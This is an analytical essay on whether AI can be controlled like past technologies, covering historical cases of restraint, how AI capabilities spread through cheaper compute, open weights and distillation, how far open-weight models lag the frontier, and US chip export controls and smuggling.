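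*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that much of the export control around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the chemicals and their ingredients rather than knowledge of how to make them.

### Heritable gene editing

By 2013 scientists were using CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to edit human cells. In principle they could also edit an embryo, and the resulting person would pass the change on to any children. No global treaty forbids this, though a European convention and many national laws do. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

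In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Chinese guidelines forbade the work but carried no serious penalty, so in December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody announced another such birth for years afterwards.

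*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites the genetic manipulation of humans as a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement. It is a good example, but restraint was easier in this case than it looks. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, wanted scientific fame, which other scientists could refuse him. Most parents who fear passing on a disease can have embryos screened instead, so few need editing. Private companies have since raised money to research embryo editing, and nobody knows yet whether the restraint will survive a strong profit motive.

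### Five conditions for control

Five conditions explain much of the difference between these outcomes. Several come from Scharre and Lamberth, who think a weapon's military value matters most and also consider whether states can check on one another and how many have to agree. Another, a scarce physical input, comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

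| Technology | Scarce physical input | Detectable activity | Few capable actors | Modest gains from defecting | Shared interest in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, between the superpowers |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | Yes, for most states | Yes |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Barely | No | Yes, so far | Yes |
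| Training a frontier model | Yes | Partly | Yes, for now | No | Weak |
| Copying a trained model | No | No | No | No | Weak |

Many laboratories could make germ weapons or use gene editing, but restraint has mostly held because few people wanted to break it. Many governments did want nuclear weapons, but their spread was limited because the material was scarce and both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. Controls on encryption failed because many people wanted it, it required no scarce material, and the major powers had no shared interest in limiting it.

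Four cases can't establish a rule, and other cases complicate it. In the early twentieth century, states agreed to limits on submarine warfare, and Scharre and Lamberth describe how those limits collapsed once war came. Submarines were large and expensive, and few countries could build them at the time, but navies found the rules impractical to follow in combat and had much to gain by ignoring them.

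Training a frontier model is like building a bomb in the first three respects. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear trade. According to Sastry and colleagues, each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company controls some steps in chipmaking. Training is harder to detect, though, because chips give off no radiation, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine.

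The resemblance weakens after that. A frontier model offers profit as well as military power, whereas a bomb earns its owner no money. *The Tragedy of Productivity* therefore argues that if either companies or armies agreed to stop racing, the other would continue. As for a shared interest in restraint, the heads of leading American companies now say they want to slow down, but China has called that a Cold War tactic.

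Copying a trained model is much more like exporting encryption software than acquiring a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues say nuclear history has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights. A bomb design alone has often not been enough, because countries also need the material and the skills. Someone with a model's weights and moderate expertise can skip the expensive training. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies can run at once, but one copy may be enough to do harm. Copying by one actor can also lead others to copy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get a technology and one defection gives the others a reason to defect.

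Until someone releases or steals them, however, the weights sit on a few companies' machines, and those companies can control copying about as well as they control training. Nuclear history suggests that such secrets may not last long. Toby Ord, in another work that Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival AI teams would stay close behind.

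### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. They point out that AI is useful across the economy, private companies build it, software is hard to detect, and no event like Hiroshima has convinced everyone of the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they matter less than critics suppose, because most of the works she reviews do not use the analogy to argue for copying a treaty. Some use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, others to identify mistakes to avoid or to remind governments that their predecessors once took very radical proposals seriously.

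This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. But the argument that an AI treaty could work because the nuclear one did depends on the same causes being present. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained by keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what stability would look like.

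The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of the danger, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative. Baker is still fairly hopeful about AI treaties, because inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track uranium.

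*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares the problems of advanced AI and nuclear rivalry on five features, including the number of actors and the difficulty of enforcement. It grades each feature from 10 (low) to 10,000 (extreme) and takes the geometric mean of the five grades. Advanced AI scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000.

The index is meant as a rule of thumb, and its scores are quite sensitive to who counts as an actor. AI gets a high grade for the number of actors because the count includes universities, open-source communities and companies that merely use AI. Counting only the few companies that can train a frontier model would give AI the same low grade as nuclear rivalry and lower its score to about 1,585. So most of the gap comes from counting people who could copy or adapt a model but couldn't have trained it.

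### The technologies nobody remembers

Maas argues that people underestimate how often others have held back from building a technology, because they mostly remember the technologies that exist and forget weapons that nobody built. His examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, although many still need proper investigation.

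One reply is that most of these inventions offered little. It is hard to think of a sensible target for Teller's bomb, and an aircraft with a reactor on board is expensive and dangerous. Other cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries seem a more likely reason.

Grace tries to meet this reply with technologies that people had good reason to want. She notes, for example, that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her research group runs AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected a large gain and held back because of possible harm to others. It has investigated three so far, according to AI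 Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost about a thousandth of that. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- Several countries have rejected or restricted nuclear power. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.
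- Drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test Covid vaccines until regulators had approved several by slower methods. Earlier trials of this kind might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month.

These sums are large enough to refute the idea that people never give up an economically valuable technology. But AI Impacts admits that it isn't clear who could have collected the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no single company stood to gain a trillion dollars by defying the scientists, and the actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion. A company that builds a better AI model, however, can charge for it directly. People have often given up large benefits to society, but much less often large benefits to themselves, so a narrower version of the reply about small gains still holds.

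Nuclear power also shows how one delay can lead to more delay. Industries usually learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them. After about 1970, regulation and protests reduced the number of new reactors, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, costs stayed high and even fewer customers wanted reactors. This is the reverse of Suleyman's cycle of falling costs and wider use. Control is more likely to work if it comes before costs start to fall, but AI already has a large industry and many researchers who have committed their careers to it.

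The historical record supports neither Suleyman's law nor much confidence in permanent control. Governments and professions have often delayed a technology or limited how widely it spread, sometimes for generations. They have rarely kept one out permanently unless hardly anyone wanted it. Whether delay and limited spread are enough depends on the danger. AI Impacts notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger the world, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

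## How AI capabilities spread beyond their first developers

Controls on past technologies mostly gained time. How much time controls on AI could gain depends on how quickly a capability spreads from the company that first develops it to everyone else, a process called diffusion. Diffusion has seven main routes. Chips get cheaper, and algorithms get more efficient. Ideas spread through papers and through people who change jobs. Some developers release their models' weights, and others sell access to their models. Competitors train on a stronger model's answers, and thieves may copy the weights. Cheaper chips and better algorithms make it easier to train a model from scratch, while the other routes let a newcomer skip some or all of that work.

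### The falling cost of training

A dollar buys more computation every year because manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip and design chips specially for AI. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew roughly 1.4 times a year. Developers also need fewer calculations for the same result as they find better model designs, training methods and data, and this saving multiplies the first. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of almost four each year.

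A simple formula gives the time until a newcomer can afford a capability that already exists. Suppose that training a model with this capability costs C today, that the newcomer's budget is B, and that the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If it cost the full $100 million, a newcomer with $1 million could train an equally capable model once the cost had fallen 100-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms alone, of roughly three to four times. Multiplying the lower figure by 1.4 for cheaper hardware gives a combined gain of 4.2 times a year, so the newcomer would wait ln(100)/ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years.

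Because the formula uses logarithms, a high price delays newcomers less than one might expect. At the same g, the same newcomer could afford a model that cost $1 billion only 1.6 years after the $100 million one. Someone with just $10,000 would wait about 6.4 years for the $100 million model. Kembery cites a similar trend, a thousandfold fall in cost over five years, and calculates that training a model like Phi-3, a small Microsoft model from 2024, would cost about $83 by 2029.

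Newer estimates of g are higher and vary widely. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With the same allowance for hardware, the low end leaves the wait at 3.2 years, while the high end raises g to 84 and cuts the wait to about one year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the yearly fall at a factor of several, and possibly ten or more. A factor of ten makes g equal to 14 and the wait 1.7 years.

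The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through these models to estimate the yearly saving. It then averages these estimates using weights that the analyst chose by judgement. Models that learned from a stronger model's answers may also look more efficient than they are, because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar method and found a median of about 10, but the individual results ran from 2 to 400 and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of a one-to-three-year wait.

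Even that may be too short for small developers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A newcomer with $1 million would gain less from these changes than a company with $100 million, but the formula assumes that everyone gets the same g. The formula also leaves out the cost of failed experiments and of engineers who know how to run a large training job.

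### Routes that skip the training

A discovery that makes training cheaper helps only those who know about it. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out almost all such details. Pilz and colleagues observed that efficiency gains had come to spread mainly through employees switching companies. An engineer who moves also knows which experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to pay to repeat them. Secrecy slows the spread of discoveries but doesn't stop it, because researchers elsewhere often make the same discovery independently.

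An open-weight release spares others the cost of training a model, but running it can still be expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, and a single home computer has practically no chance of running it (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The release therefore mostly helps companies, universities and governments that own or rent servers.

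Individuals get a new capability a little later, when smaller models reach the same level. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up to a given frontier model's performance within a year. Large models speed this up. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that once a frontier model can write out good step-by-step reasoning, developers can train smaller and cheaper models to imitate it.

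Paid access spreads AI capabilities fastest. On the day a company puts a model on sale, anyone it accepts as a customer can use the model's capabilities through a website or a programming interface, without needing chips or expertise. Almost any business can afford the prices. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to it and $10 per million it generates, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

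Customers can also use this access for distillation. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model thousands of questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own "student" model on them. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused many times. The student doesn't gain all the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs advanced chips.

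Companies that sell access to AI models have little control over who ends up with the models' outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. An intruder has to get into the developer's network, find the weights, copy them out unnoticed and then find enough chips to run them. The size of the file is only a modest obstacle, since one as big as Kimi's would take about twelve hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An insider could also take the knowledge needed to build a model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing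 them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Falling costs make AI capabilities available to more people, but they also help the leading companies advance, so others won't necessarily catch up soon. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance over time. For example, the same improvement helps a university train a model like last year's and helps OpenAI train its next one.

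In one illustration of how efficiency gains spread AI capabilities, a very large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with some new capability. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By then, the large investor has far better models than the other two can afford.

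In practice, the leaders' budgets grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, a leading company's effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 15-fold. A developer whose budget stays the same gets 4.2 times as much effective compute as the year before, so the leader's advantage grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At these rates, small developers fall further behind the frontier even as they gain abilities that nobody had a few years earlier.

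Customers help keep the leading closed developers ahead. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task collapses, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable that people pay for. The newsletter's article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may gain a further technical edge by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers that only release model files don't receive.

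Leading AI developers lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so even the richest company can now build one that is hardly any better than a student's. Pilz and colleagues note that most uses of AI still seem far from such a limit.

Whether this is reassuring depends on the harm in question. A country worried about falling behind a military rival cares about the gap at the frontier. But if a certain level of capability is enough to help someone make a pathogen, the danger begins when that capability becomes widely available, however far ahead the best models are by then. A better model can sometimes defend against a weaker one, for instance by finding software flaws first. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works as well in biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure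 for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best public measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale.

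On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

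Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models on average. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. A stricter version requires it to have the higher score outright. Epoch AI has also measured the lag in particular skills, in studies collected under *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

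| Measure | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Overall index, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Overall index, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
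| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

These figures show no clear trend towards zero. Epoch AI's earlier average lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in 2026. A developer on a fixed budget would have fallen further behind over this period. The companies that release open-weight models have kept up, so they must be spending more each year, learning from the leaders, or both.

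### What a benchmark lag can miss

Developers know the questions in public benchmarks and can tune their models to them. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would explain why their models do worse on private tests. Their models may also do worse in real use than public benchmarks suggest. In Agent Arena, which ranks models by how people's work sessions with AI agents turn out, Kimi K3.1 Pro placed first among open-weight models but only 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions.

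The real lag may also be longer than any of these figures. Raschka and Epoch AI can only test models that companies make available, and the leading companies keep some of their best models to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one.

A lag measured in days also doesn't show how much the leaders achieve in that time. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, it was three points behind the best model on Artificial Analysis's other ranking, the Intelligence Index. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew because the closed companies had released better models, which is an example of the performance effect. Raschka warns that the tests behind this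 index change between versions, so such comparisons are rough.

A model that trails the frontier on average can still be good enough for a dangerous attack. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI reported that month that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

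### How much distillation explains

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It says the companies got around regional bans by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. It adds that when a seller blocked one path, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

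The advisory's central claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. It calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the value of the data taken from American models. It also accuses Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Distillation is a common and legal technique, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

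The advisory is unusually detailed, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but that isn't what the advisory claims. The volume of data also doesn't establish how much distillation helped. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions in a modern training set, but developers can use distilled answers late in training, when a few thousand good examples may be valuable.

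Reuters found the same disagreement in November. An American official said that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If distillation is the main reason, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better. If it is only one factor among several, Chinese developers would stay fairly close even without training on American models' answers, and distillation would explain less of how they cope with export controls on chips.

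Moonshot credits Kimi K3's leap in performance to its own inventions, including a new training algorithm and a new model architecture. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation before it appeared. He calls this the most direct counter-example to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

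It does count against that extreme version. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so whatever K3 had learned from Claude would have carried over. Original inventions don't rule out borrowed data either, since a company can use both. Amazon designs its own AI chips, yet its Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi in December. That could mean that Moonshot gained a lot from distillation, or that it has better engineers.

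The American official's view seems too strong given the public evidence, which shows that distillation was widespread but not how much each model gained from it. To measure the gain, a company would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, and none of the six has an incentive to publish the result. Because distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

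Distillation may be hard to stop. The advisory recommends that companies detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing it. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American government's plans would frighten Chinese companies. The first model that Moonshot trains from scratch under the tighter defences should be a better test than K3.1 Pro.

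## Controls on chips, model weights and releases

Governments and companies are trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading through distillation and several other routes. They restrict the sale of AI chips, guard the weights of finished models, limit who may use or download a model, and keep some of its discoveries secret. Most of the effort has gone into chips, the only physical objects on that list.

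### Why chips are a choke point

Regulators can control chips in ways that are nearly impossible with software. Sastry and colleagues explain that large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they fill whole buildings and use a great deal of electricity. A seller can refuse a customer, and an inspector can count the chips and measure their speed. Control is also easier because so few companies can make them.

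This concentration results from cost and experience. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon using light from tin droplets that a laser has turned into plasma. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each one costs well over $100 million. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, so its owner has to sell an enormous number of chips to recover the money. Engineers also learn from each production run how to get more working chips out of the next one, and TSMC, in Taiwan, has had the most practice.

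The United States makes few of the most advanced chips, but it claims authority over those made elsewhere. Under its "foreign direct product rule", a chip from a foreign factory falls under American export law if the factory used certain American technology or tools, as practically all advanced factories do. American export law therefore applies to TSMC, Nvidia, the companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips, and anyone who resells those servers.

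### American export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted AI chip sales to China on 7 October 2022. It has changed the rules repeatedly since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China the fastest AI chips or the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | New limits cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China, and Chinese companies' purchases in other countries |
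| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide system of licences for chips and adds some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Officials may approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | The rules extend to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and to sales in five more countries; the Diffusion Rule formally ends |

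The 2022 US export limits applied to chips that combined a fast processor with fast links to other chips. Nvidia legally avoided them by keeping the fast processor but slowing the links, and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole, but many H800s were already in Chinese data centres by then.

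In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse any licence for a chip as fast as the H200. The new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), lets them approve a sale to China if the exporter meets several conditions. American customers must not have to wait longer for their own chips, shipments to China may not exceed half of the number sold in the United States, and an American laboratory has to test samples. The presumption of refusal stayed in place for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries, so a Chinese company could now, at least on paper, get an H200 more easily in China than in a country such as Malaysia.

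The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains how it works in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence now, unless their parent company is American.

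The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. In three months at 40% of top speed, they could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, around a tenth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute to adapt models and serve some customers, but far too little to train a frontier model. It applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a customer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and run a model on them, though training one that way would be awkward.

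Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody will know how well the rule works before February 2027.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's best chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who put them into servers and sell the servers to data centres and cloud companies. Huang said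 Nvidia could not control every step.

Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms such as Alibaba and has spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Its history shows how companies can get around the rules. In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. About three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singaporean entity, and within four days Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that it had no customers or experience of running data centres at the time, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then became its main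 customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. American rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them legally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

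Renting chips is distinct from smuggling them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complaining that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. For most of the past four years, companies regarded this as legal. The government now disputes the legality of some earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster considers that position contestable. A rented chip is also easier to deal with than a smuggled one, because it stays in a known building and the operator can cut the customer off.

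Smugglers use several other routes. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace chips acquired by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port.

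McGuire thinks the most important question at the hearing was how many chips had reached China, and Huang did not answer it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would make up a fifth of China's AI compute at the low end of Epoch's range, about a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

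*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about a million of them. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, though the 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from almost a year later and the newer chips do more work per watt.

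### Whether the controls have delayed China

By the median estimate, smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI compute and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, roughly a third of China's. China therefore had only about 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips. Export controls are only part of the reason, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres. But Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

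A delay is harder to find in the models. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still only months behind the American frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap for open models had narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's averages do not show the same narrowing.

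Neither set of figures shows what would have happened without the controls, and the leaks make that harder to judge. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, Kimi's short lag is poor evidence of what a Chinese company can do without American chips. The controls have probably limited how much compute China has, which affects how many experiments its companies can run and how many customers they can serve. There is much less evidence that the controls have kept any particular capability out of China for long.

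Critics also argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Huang made this case in 2025, when he called the controls a failure. They reason that a Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which then earns more, gets more practice and attracts more programmers to write software for its chips. Eventually China would not need American chips, and the choke point would be gone. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the problems for compute governance.

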